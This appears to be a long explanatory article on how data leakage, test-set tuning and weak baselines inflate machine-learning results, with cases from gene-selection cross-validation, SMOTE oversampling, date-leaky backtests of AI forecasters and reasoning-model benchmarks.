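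Stanford University's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* give the example of classifying 200 people by whether they have cancer, using 1,000 gene measurements. The researcher picks the 20 most significant genes using everyone's data, then estimates the error by cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the people into groups, trains a model on all but one group, tests it on the group left out, and repeats this until every group has been the test set. The test is unfair because the researcher has already used data from the people in each test group to choose the genes.

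A standard textbook demonstration shows how badly target leakage can distort an error estimate. It uses 50 cases in two equal classes and 5,000 columns of random numbers unrelated to the classes, so no classifier can have a true error rate below 50%. The demonstration selects the 100 columns most correlated with the labels across all 50 cases, then cross-validates a classifier that gives each case the label of its nearest neighbour on those columns. Over 50 simulations, the average estimated error is 3%.

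Chance correlations explain the result. With 50 cases, the correlation between a column of noise and the labels varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√49, or 0.14. The top 100 of 5,000 columns are the top 2%, which under a bell curve lie more than 2.05 standard deviations above zero, so each selected column has a correlation of at least about 0.29. One such column predicts the label poorly, but with all 100 together, cases of the same class are noticeably closer to each other than to cases of the other class, so a case's nearest neighbour nearly always has the right label.

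The labels of the held-out cases helped produce those correlations, so holding the cases back afterwards doesn't remove the correlations. In the demonstration, the correlations computed on ten random held-out cases alone average about 0.28, when they should average about zero. Choosing the columns again in each round, using only that round's training cases, fixes the problem. The correlations in the held-out cases then average about zero, and the estimated error returns to about 50%.

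This shows that cross-validation works if it covers every step that uses the labels. Screening columns without the labels is safer, for instance by keeping the 1,000 that vary most. But Sharma cites work by Moscovich and Rosset showing that such screening can still bias the estimate in either direction.

### Oversampling before the split

When one outcome is rare, a model can score well by almost never predicting it. Many researchers respond by oversampling, which means adding copies or imitations of the rare cases to the data. A popular method called SMOTE takes a rare case *x*<sub>i</sub>, picks another rare case *x*<sub>j</sub> close to it, and creates a synthetic case somewhere on the line between them:

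$$\tilde{x} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Adding synthetic cases made by blending real ones is harmless if it is done after the split and only to the training set. If it is done before the split, synthetic cases in the training set may be blends of real test cases, and the test set will contain many blends of training cases.

The premature-birth papers that Lones described made this mistake, and their near-perfect scores collapsed once reviewers corrected them. The papers used recordings of the electrical activity of the uterus, and premature births were a small minority. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) showed that applying SMOTE before the split put close neighbours in both the training and test sets, which inflated the scores. Princeton University's list records leakage of some kind in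 21 of the 24 papers that Vandewiele and colleagues reviewed.

SMOTE can inflate a score in this way even if the recordings contain no information about the birth. It places synthetic cases on lines between the few real premature births, so almost every premature case in the test set, real or synthetic, has close neighbors in the training set, while the full-term births have none. A classifier can then separate the two groups by recognizing crowded lines of points, without learning anything about pregnancy.

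*Prediction of Preterm Deliveries from EHG Signals Using Machine Learning* reports that, on such recordings, no classifier had an AUC above 0.61 before oversampling, and most failed to identify a single premature birth. The paper attributes this to the shortage of premature cases to learn from. That is a reasonable guess, but blending the same few recordings adds no new information about pregnancy, so a jump to near-perfect scores after oversampling would be a warning sign.

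A more recent case concerns models that predict customer churn, or which customers will cancel their contracts. Researchers often test these models on a public dataset of 7,043 telephone customers, of whom 26.5% left. According to *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026), the most cited study on this dataset reports 99.01% accuracy, and several others report 95% or more. Roy trained ten kinds of classifier, each with 15 random seeds, and applied SMOTE either before or after the split.

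Roy also repeated the comparison with class weighting, which makes mistakes on the rare class count for more during training but creates no new cases. The table gives accuracy and F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted leavers who left with the share of actual leavers the model identified.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE after the split | 76.8% | 0.579 |
| SMOTE before the split | 84.0% | 0.839 |
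| Class weighting, correct order | 76.6% | 0.570 |
| Class weighting, faulty order | 76.7% | 0.572 |

Applying SMOTE before the split raised F1 by 26 points on a 100-point scale. Roy's abstract gives 13.1 points because it averages the SMOTE runs with the class-weighting runs, where F1 hardly changed. In the faulty order with class weighting, only scaling happened before the split, and it made almost no difference.

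Roy attributes the inflation to SMOTE's blending of training and test cases, and found that about 37% of the synthetic cases in the training set had at least one parent in the test set. This is close to the expected rate. With a fifth of the cases in the test set, the chance that at least one of two parents is there is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

But part of the rise in F1 comes from the change in class balance. SMOTE made the two classes equal in size before the split, so half the cases in the faulty test set are leavers, compared with about a quarter in the correct one. F1 rises when the class it measures becomes more common, even if the model stays the same. On a test set that was half leavers, the average model from the correct pipeline would have an F1 of about 0.68 instead of 0.58. So about 10 of the 26 points come from the class balance, and the other 16 or so from SMOTE's blends. Nearly two-thirds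 of the leavers in the faulty test set are synthetic, so its score doesn't describe any real group of customers.

Roy's classifiers averaged only 84% even with the faulty order, so the audit doesn't explain the published 99%. Roy did not reproduce the original method, which used a variant called SMOTE-ENN that also deletes cases whose label disagrees with most of their neighbours'. Doing this before the split would remove many of the hardest cases from the test set, which could account for much of the gap. Roy found that the most cited studies' descriptions are consistent with resampling before the split but not detailed enough to confirm it.

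Roy also examined the total a customer has paid, a column that looks suspicious but does not leak the answer. The total is almost exactly the monthly charge multiplied by the number of months, so it repeats information in other inputs, and it does not depend on whether the customer later left. Removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### How large the inflation is on average

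Roth and Sharma each measured several leaks by training a model with a correct pipeline, then with one deliberate leak on the same data and split, and recording the change in AUC. Roth used 2,047 public datasets. Sharma used six public and two artificial datasets, with three kinds of model, five random splits and five kinds of leak, for a total of 600 pairs of runs.

Roth groups the leaks into four classes by how they work:

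- Estimation leakage means computing something like a mean for scaling on all the data.
- Selection leakage means test-set tuning.
- Memorization leakage means training on copies of cases or on synthetic versions of them.
- Boundary leakage means splitting at random when the model will really face later dates or new groups.

| Leak | Change in AUC, Roth | Change in AUC, Sharma |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling computed on all the data | 0.000 | 0.000 |
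| Target encoding computed on all the data | +0.021 | +0.024 |
| Columns chosen with all the labels | +0.001 with few columns per case, +0.018 with many | +0.019 |
| Copies of test cases in the training set | +0.013 to +0.026 | +0.015 |
| Best of ten configurations, chosen by test score | +0.040 | not tested |
| Random split of records that change over time | +0.023 | not tested |

The two studies agree closely where they overlap, which is reassuring because they used different data and code. Leaks that involve the labels or repeat test cases inflate the score by around 0.02, while scaling on all the data has no measurable effect. Roth concludes that the leak textbooks warn about most is the least important one. That holds for ordinary scaling, but not for normalization that uses labels, as in the cancer microbiome study.

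Oversampling before the split inflates scores more on small datasets. Roth drew samples of different sizes from the same datasets and found that it raised AUC by an average of 0.247 with 50 cases, 0.109 with 500 and 0.069 with 2,000. With more real data, a model depends less on the synthetic cases. SMOTE inflated scores about as much as plain copying did, so blending cases instead of copying them offers no protection.

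Both studies cover only tabular data with two possible outcomes, and neither tested text, images or large neural networks. Roth and Sharma each worked alone. Roth, who used a large language model as the main tool for writing and analysis, has not yet released the raw results.

Some of Roth's numbers also need explaining. In one experiment, reporting the best of ten random seeds produced a gain of 0.045. In another, the gain was 0.016 for random forests and zero for logistic regression. When Roth combined four leaks in one pipeline, the total effect was typically about 3% of the sum of the separate effects. Roth's explanation, that the strongest leak sets a ceiling, doesn't account for this, because the total would then be about as large as the strongest leak's effect alone, which is far more than 3% of the sum. The shared rows of the table are more trustworthy than these findings because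 Sharma's results agree with them.

On four of the eight datasets in Sharma's study, the correct pipeline already had an AUC above 0.98, so a leak could barely raise it. The experiments on target encoding and choosing columns also relied on added noise, which isolates the leak but may not match how it occurs in practice.

### Why single cases can be much larger than the average

An average gain of 0.02 is compatible with premature-birth models that rose from chance to near perfection, because a small average can include a few very large gains. If 95 out of 100 leaky projects gain 0.01 and the other five gain 0.30, the average is below 0.025. Those five are also the most likely to attract attention, since their results are the most impressive.

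The extreme examples combine conditions that were rare in the two studies. The noise demonstration has 100 columns for every case, while Roth's typical dataset has about 18 columns and 1,900 cases, or roughly one column for every 100 cases. That leaves far fewer chance correlations to choose from, and each is much weaker because there are so many cases. Among the 49 Roth datasets with more than one column for every ten cases, using all the labels to choose columns raised AUC by as much as 0.10.

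A false gain can also be larger when honest performance is weak, as the *d*(1 − *a*) formula shows for accuracy. In Sharma's study, target encoding raised AUC by 0.098 on survey data about extramarital affairs, where the honest AUC was about 0.70, but had practically no effect on a wine dataset with an honest AUC of 0.997. Premature birth was an extreme case of weak honest performance, because the honest models were close to guessing. A leak therefore tends to produce its largest gains on problems that nobody can yet solve, where a breakthrough would also be most welcome.

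Most importantly, neither study included the most obvious kind of leak, an input recorded after the outcome. Duplicates affect only some test cases, and target encoding usually reveals the outcome only weakly. A column like the purchase tax in the house-price example gives the answer for every case, so it can take a model from guessing to near-perfect predictions at any sample size. The averages in the table don't measure how common such columns are or how much they inflate published results.

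The size of a surprising gain helps narrow down its cause. If a team's AUC has jumped by 0.20 on a dataset of several thousand cases, and a reviewer finds that the team scaled the data before splitting it, that is a real mistake but almost certainly doesn't explain the gain. The next things to check are when each input was recorded and whether the test set contains copies or synthetic cases.

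## Forecasting tests that let the future in

In a forecasting test, any input recorded after the event may contain the answer. The direct way to test an AI forecaster is to collect its predictions and wait for the outcomes, but that can take months or years. Researchers therefore often run a backtest, in which they ask the system to forecast questions that have already resolved as if from an earlier cutoff date. This gives a score immediately, but the score measures forecasting only if the system has no information from after the cutoff.

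The usual measure is the Brier score. It averages the squared distance between each forecast probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose a system gives 80% to an event that happens, and 30% and 60% to two that don't. Its squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and their average, 0.163, is its Brier score. Lower scores are better: a forecaster who knows every answer scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Scores on different sets of questions are not comparable, because some sets are much easier. If the events in a set happen 5% of the time, someone who always says 5% will score about 0.05 without any insight into individual cases.

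### How the answer gets into a backtest

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how information from the future can enter a forecasting test through the choice of questions, the search results and the training data.

A question's presence in a test can reveal its answer. In 2021 someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a researcher in 2025 could include the question in a backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system with access to the 2025 date can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed yet. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another. They recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the date of the test.

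Most forecasting systems also search for news, and their builders rely on the search engine's date filter to hide later pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organization of atomic bomb survivors, and limited the results to January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which was announced in October. Even genuinely old pages can leak later information through their ranking. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

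Finally, the outcome may have been in the model's training data. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff date as guidance for users, but don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and denied knowing about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly gave 15 November as the date Presidents Biden and Xi had met, which became public only on 8 November. They add that this may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October.

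### What date filters let through

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how common the problem is for two search engines. They took 393 resolved questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and used the day each question opened as the cutoff. For each question they collected about 100 pages through Google's date filter and did the same with DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 questions. An OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, then graded how much each page revealed about the answer.

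| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 | 389 |
| Pages | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a strong hint or the answer | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

On a sample of 134 pages, the model's grade matched the human grade 76% of the time, and most disagreements were by one step.

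One question, with a cutoff in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. It also let through a 2016 article whose text contained nothing from after the cutoff, but whose list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date on the page doesn't solve the problem, because that date can be wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal the answer, as when a question asked whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024 and a timeline of their conflict ran to 2025 without listing a war.

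El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts by having gpt-oss-120b answer 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 without search results, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 (given as 0.10 in the paper's abstract) with only pages that contained a strong hint or the answer.

The clean pages had hardly helped, but a developer who didn't know about the leak would conclude that adding search had cut the system's error by more than half. According to Metaculus's review of the field, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), the best language models were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year on one leading benchmark in late 2025. At that rate, the apparent gain of 0.134 would take more than eight years.

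The inflation in a typical backtest is probably smaller, because all 93 questions here had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model saw the leaky pages without the many clean ones a search would normally return. If the same gain applied to 41% of questions and the others gained nothing, the average score would improve by about 0.055. That would still be enough to reverse a conclusion. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, pointed out that one of the more careful systems of 2024 trailed the human crowd by 0.03.

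### The "superhuman" forecaster of 2024

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. The bot used GPT-4o to search for news, list reasons for and against an event, and estimate its probability. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that the bot was 87.7% (± 1.4) accurate on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, compared with 87.0% for the site's crowd of human forecasters. They called the bot superhuman because it matched the crowd, which usually outperforms individuals. To keep out later information, they relied on GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023 and limited the search to articles from before a set date.

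Critics quickly found flaws in both safeguards. One test question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A critic searched Google for the topic with a cutoff of 1 October 2023, and the top result was an article dated August 2022 that contained updates from April 2024. Danny Halawi, the lead author of the system that had trailed the crowd by 0.03, noted that GPT-4o could name the person who became Speaker of the US House of Representatives in late October 2023, an event that was also the subject of a Metaculus question in the dataset.

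The bot also beat the crowd only after its forecasts were adjusted. Its original Brier score was 0.0999, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.0952, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The score improved to 0.0934 after Platt scaling, a formula that makes probabilities more or less extreme to fit known results. The crowd's forecasts were not scaled in the same way for the comparison.

Halawi then ran the Center's code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023. The bot now scored 0.195, clearly worse than the crowd's 0.141. Halawi posted this informal test on social media, and the new questions may have been harder for the bot for reasons unrelated to leakage. Users of the public demo found other weaknesses. One got a 35% chance that Iran would have a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only a 30% chance before 2040, although the longer period includes the shorter one.

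The bot's developers replied that they had screened the articles more strictly than critics assumed. This claim has some support. Paleka and colleagues note that the system discarded articles that obviously contained later information, and a critic who read the code found that it checked when an article was last updated. Such filters help, but the page about Finland would have passed a check of its update date. The developers also stood by the word "superhuman". In their announcement, they had explained that they meant roughly crowd-level accuracy and conceded that the bot did poorly on very recent events.

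Some of the critics had a stake in the outcome. Halawi had built a competing system, and FutureSearch, which criticized this paper and three others, disclosed that cheap superhuman bots would make much of its work obsolete. FutureSearch also withdrew one of its criticisms within days, after a reader pointed out that it had misread how the Center scored the crowd. But anyone could repeat the Iran search or ask GPT-4o about the Speaker, so those objections don't depend on the critics' motives. They show that the backtest could not support the claim, though nobody has established how much of the 87.7% came from leakage.

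### Results on events still to come

Questions about future events cannot leak their outcomes, and tests that use them provide the best current evidence. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions before the events happen. The professionals' forecasts are hidden so that the bots cannot copy them. In the third quarter of 2024, when the Center made its announcement, the bots trailed by 11.3 points per question, on a scale where 0 is a tie. They trailed by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in the spring 2026 tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest gap as 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), although four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

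A second live benchmark, ForecastBench, supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, mostly working alone, and that AI systems might be copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself acknowledges that its comparison relies on extrapolating from 2024. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* adds that the newer systems and the superforecasters have answered no questions in common.

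Metaculus replied that its own tournaments have compared bots and professionals on the same questions since 2024. That makes them firmer evidence, and in them the best bots perform about as well as a team of strong human forecasters. The Center's backtest had suggested a similar result about two years earlier, when bots in live tests were still well behind.

### Keeping later information out

Live tests are slow, so developers still need backtests to compare versions of a system. Each remedy has its own cost.

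| Remedy | Cost | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about events still to come | Weeks or months of waiting, and new questions each round | Other people's forecasts, which the system may copy |
| Search a frozen archive | The system can find only what someone saved | Outcomes learned in training, and hints from a modern ranking |
| Screen live search results | Some legitimate old pages disappear | Pages the screen misjudges, and outcomes learned in training |
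| Use only questions that resolved after the training cutoff | Few usable questions, and a new set for each generation of models | Later training data than stated, and leaky search results |

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes FABench, a backtest that combines several of these remedies. Its questions are set on 1 July 2026, after the pretraining cutoffs of the models it tests. Half of the results of each search come from an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before that date. The software ranks these pages using only the archive's own text. The other half come from the live web, and a language model reviews each of those pages without seeing the question or the answer. In runs that used only the live web, this reviewer withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more careful second review of 3,087 pages found 14 that had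 passed even though they disclosed later information.

The reviewer must not see the answer, because a filter that uses it can introduce its own bias. The filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) checks pages against the known outcome. Wang and colleagues point out that it removed a genuine prediction of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the prediction proved correct.

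With these safeguards, search improved the models' scores by an average of 3.4 points on a 100-point version of the Brier score. On the same scale, the leaky pages in El Lahib and colleagues' experiment improved scores by about 16 points. The questions and models differ, but when a search tool helps several times as much as screened search, there is good reason to read the pages it found.

Researchers can also save the evidence while a question is still open. *ForecastGym* (2026) runs its searches at the time of the forecast and stores the results for later tests, so the tests don't rely on the dates shown on web pages. This method can't be used for questions that closed before anyone began collecting evidence.

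### Correcting for what the model remembers

Clean search results don't help if the model learned the outcome in training. A model's weights can't contain outcomes from after its release, so questions that resolve later are safe to use, but it takes time for enough of them to resolve. Many researchers instead compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its stated training cutoff, and suspect leakage if it does better on the earlier ones.

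*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, August 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorized an outcome. Four still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions, by as much as 0.061 Brier points. A model has legitimately learned more about the months around its cutoff than about later ones, which produces the same pattern in its scores as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores from the model alone cannot distinguish the two, however many there are.

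They solve this with outside information. If the exact cutoff is known, they look for a sudden jump in error there, since ordinary knowledge should go stale gradually. Alternatively, they use a control model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. In an invented example, a model's Brier score is 0.15 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it, while the control's goes from 0.18 to 0.20 on the same questions. The model's score worsens by 0.05 and the control's by 0.02. The control's change is the normal effect of time, so the remaining 0.03 is leakage. Adding that to the model's 0.15 gives a leakage-adjusted score of 0.18 for the earlier questions.

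Even a partial memory of the outcome can distort a score considerably. Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would give 40% to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a trace of the outcome in its training data moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error drops by three-quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the squared error.

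Zhang and Stadie tested the method by planting a leak. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. The leak did not improve the Brier score on questions without such documents, but improved it by about 0.01 points with one document per question and by 0.063 with 64. The method found the leak at the right date and found none in the clean copy.

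Among current models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. Five other models that looked suspicious on the simple check showed no significant leakage, though the tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. The 0.078 should not be used directly as a correction, because in the planted-leak experiment the jump at the cutoff was about twice the true average inflation. This was partly because learning the outcomes had also made the model worse on later questions.

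A full correction needs a control whose knowledge ages the same way as the model's. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control, the estimated leakage rose. The method also assumes that the model cannot search, so it cannot correct a backtest whose search results contain the answers.

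## Tuning on the test set and comparing with a weak baseline

A system's reported gain can be too large even if none of the test answers leaked to it. Its builders may have chosen it for its test score, or compared it with a baseline that scored lower than it should have.

### The best of many equal runs

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right. Its score on any one test will vary around 50% by luck. If *p* is the true accuracy and *n* the number of questions, the typical size of that variation, called the standard error, is

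$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

This is 2.2 percentage points for 500 questions and 9.1 for 30.

Now suppose a team tries *K* equally good settings and reports the best score. On average, that score exceeds the true accuracy by the standard error times *e*<sub>K</sub>, the expected maximum of *K* draws from a standard bell curve:

$$e_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

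Here φ is the height of the curve at *x* and Φ is the area under it to the left of *x*.

| Equal settings tried | *e*<sub>K</sub> | False gain, 500 questions | False gain, 30 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 14 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 6.1 | 25 |

A team that tries 20 settings on 500 questions can therefore expect to report about 54%, a gain of 4 points without any real improvement. With 30 questions and ten random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices), it can expect to report 64%, a gain of 14 points.

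These figures assume that the settings are equally good. If their true accuracies vary as much as their scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points in both cases, the best of 20 will score about 5.9 points above the average on the larger test, and half of that lead will be a real difference in accuracy.

The figures also assume that the chance errors in the settings' scores are independent, which is rarely true, because two versions of a model tend to miss the same hard questions. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the shared error moves all the scores together and doesn't affect which is best, so the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, from 4 points to 2 or from 14 to 7.

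*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with ten seeds on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American school competition. The model averaged 20.7%, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points between seeds. If the seeds' scores were independent, the standard deviation would be 7.4 points, so the correlation between them was about 0.74. Picking the best of ten seeds would therefore add about 6 points to the average score, instead of the 11 expected from independent scores. That is still larger than many published improvements. The gain also depends heavily on the size of the test, so Roth's average gain of 0.040 AUC from the best of ten configurations is a poor guide to a 30-question exam.

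The false gain from tuning on the test set cancels out, on average, if the baseline gets as many tries as the new method. If a team tunes its own method 20 times and runs the baseline once, the reported improvement includes all of that false gain.

### Remedies and their limits

The usual remedy is to choose the model by its validation score. Luck inflates the chosen model's validation score but not its test score, because luck on one set of questions doesn't carry over to another. But if the team dislikes the test score, changes the model and tests it again, it is using the test set as a second validation set, and the test score can become inflated too.

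When data are scarce, a team can use nested cross-validation. In the outer loop, the team holds out one group of cases at a time, picks a setting by an inner cross-validation on the remaining cases, and scores that choice on the held-out group. With five groups in each loop and 20 settings, this takes 505 training runs, which is too many for large language models. The result measures how well the whole tuning procedure works, not how good any one model is. A team can still overfit this estimate by repeatedly changing the procedure and rerunning it.

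Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a reusable holdout. Whenever the team requests a score, the software compares the model's scores on the training data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out cases. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After a set number of such disagreements, it stops returning scores. The noise has to be large enough to hide individual cases but small enough to leave the score useful, so the method needs a large test set and would not help with one of 30 questions.

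Competition organizers often limit how many times a team may submit. If a team simply picks its best score, a tenfold cut in submissions reduces the false gain less than a tenfold increase in test questions. On 500 questions, cutting the number of tries from 200 to 20 lowers the false gain from 6.1 points to 4.2. Keeping 200 tries but using 5,000 questions would lower it to 1.9.

Limits do more against a team that learns from each score. Suppose it submits *K* sheets of coin flips to a test of *n* yes-or-no questions. It reverses all the answers on every sheet that scored below 50%, then lets the sheets vote on each question. The expected accuracy of the vote is roughly

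$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\pi n}}\right)$$

On 500 questions, the vote scores 69% with 200 sheets and 56% with 20, although the team knows nothing about the subject. Many competitions therefore use a second hidden test set for the final ranking, on which the vote's score would fall to 50%.

### What the rebuilt test sets showed

Researchers spent years tuning image classifiers on the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original collection procedures to build new versions of both, with about 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy on the new sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

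Recht and colleagues concluded that these drops were not evidence that the field had overfitted its test sets, though later papers sometimes cite them as proof that it had. If reusing the test sets had caused the drops, the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost less. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test sets corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set.

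Recht and colleagues suggested that the new images were slightly harder. When they built another ImageNet test set from the images that human annotators agreed on most, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test set.

A rough calculation of the selection effect supports them. Their original ImageNet test set had 50,000 images, so a measured accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. Picking the best of 1,000 equally accurate models would add only about 0.6 points, far too little to explain a drop of 11 points. But selection can raise the best score much more on a benchmark of 30 or 500 questions, and language-model researchers use several benchmarks that small.

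### How a baseline comes to score too low

A baseline can look worse than it is, as Graph WaveNet did in some traffic-forecasting papers. For language models, this can happen without any change to the baseline itself.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the temperature setting controls how random each choice is. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1 for nine models, scores changed by up to 15 points. Varying top-p, a related setting that excludes the least likely tokens, changed scores by up to 8 points.

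A token limit can cut off a long solution before the final answer, so that a correct solution counts as a failure. The wording and format of the prompt also affect the score. Chat models do best with their own chat template, the fixed markup around each message, but a template can hurt a base model that has never seen one.

Finally, the grader has to find the answer. Many mathematics graders look for it inside a typesetting command that draws a box, and count a parse failure as wrong. If a model solves 64% of the problems but forgets the box on a fifth of those, it will score 51%. Teaching it to draw the box would add 13 points without improving its mathematics. (Parse failures can distort safety tests as well.)

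These faults tend to favor a newly trained model over its baseline. Training often uses the same prompt, token limit and answer format as the test, so the new model has adapted to the test setup and the baseline has not.

### The Sober Look study

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested how many recent gains in mathematical reasoning would survive a fair comparison. Most of these gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. They reran the published models on the same evaluation harness and type of hardware, with suitable templates and settings tuned for each model. They averaged each score over ten seeds for the three small competitions and three seeds for the three larger benchmarks, which include the 500-problem MATH-500.

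Part of their results appears below, as percentages. The first row of each group is the baseline from which the others started.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
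| Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

The Open-RS models had reportedly gained 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but on the common harness they were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. DeepScaleR's gains were real, as were those of the models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The Qwen-based models rose by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, although Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored higher.

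LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 but almost nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older exam. That is plausible, but the 2025 exam was also harder for nearly every model, and each exam has only 30 questions. Averaging over ten seeds reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but not the noise from having so few questions. Models trained on worked solutions from stronger models kept more of their gains on the newer exam. OpenThinker, for example, gained about 18 points over its baseline on each exam.

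The study reports a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between seeds, but the true standard deviation of a score on 30 independently answered questions cannot exceed 9.1 points. The 15-point figure is probably the difference between the best and worst of 20 runs. The study also reports differences of 1 to 2 points between two harnesses, but one of the two models it tested scored 22.2% on one harness and 17.7% on the other. With three seeds each, even that 4.5-point difference could be due to chance.

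Choosing each model's best temperature by its benchmark score would itself be test-set tuning. It would inflate all the scores, but it wouldn't favor any model as long as each was tested at the same number of temperatures.

### Gains from random rewards

A baseline of this kind was publicly disputed in 2025. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with deliberately bad rewards. (Rulin Shao's group is at the University of Washington and is not the Shao of the traffic-forecasting comparison.) Normally the model writes several answers to each problem, and software rewards the correct ones. Shao and colleagues used 16 answers per problem and also tried rewarding the model's most common answer, any answer in a box, only wrong answers, or answers picked by a coin flip.

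Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. Coin-flip rewards raised this by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly gained little from the bad rewards or got worse. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an earlier account by a co-author on Interconnects, gave a gain of 15.8 points for random rewards. The paper's breakdown shows a gain of 15.6 points after 150 training steps, and the 21.4 comes from a run of 300, so the length of training probably explains the difference.

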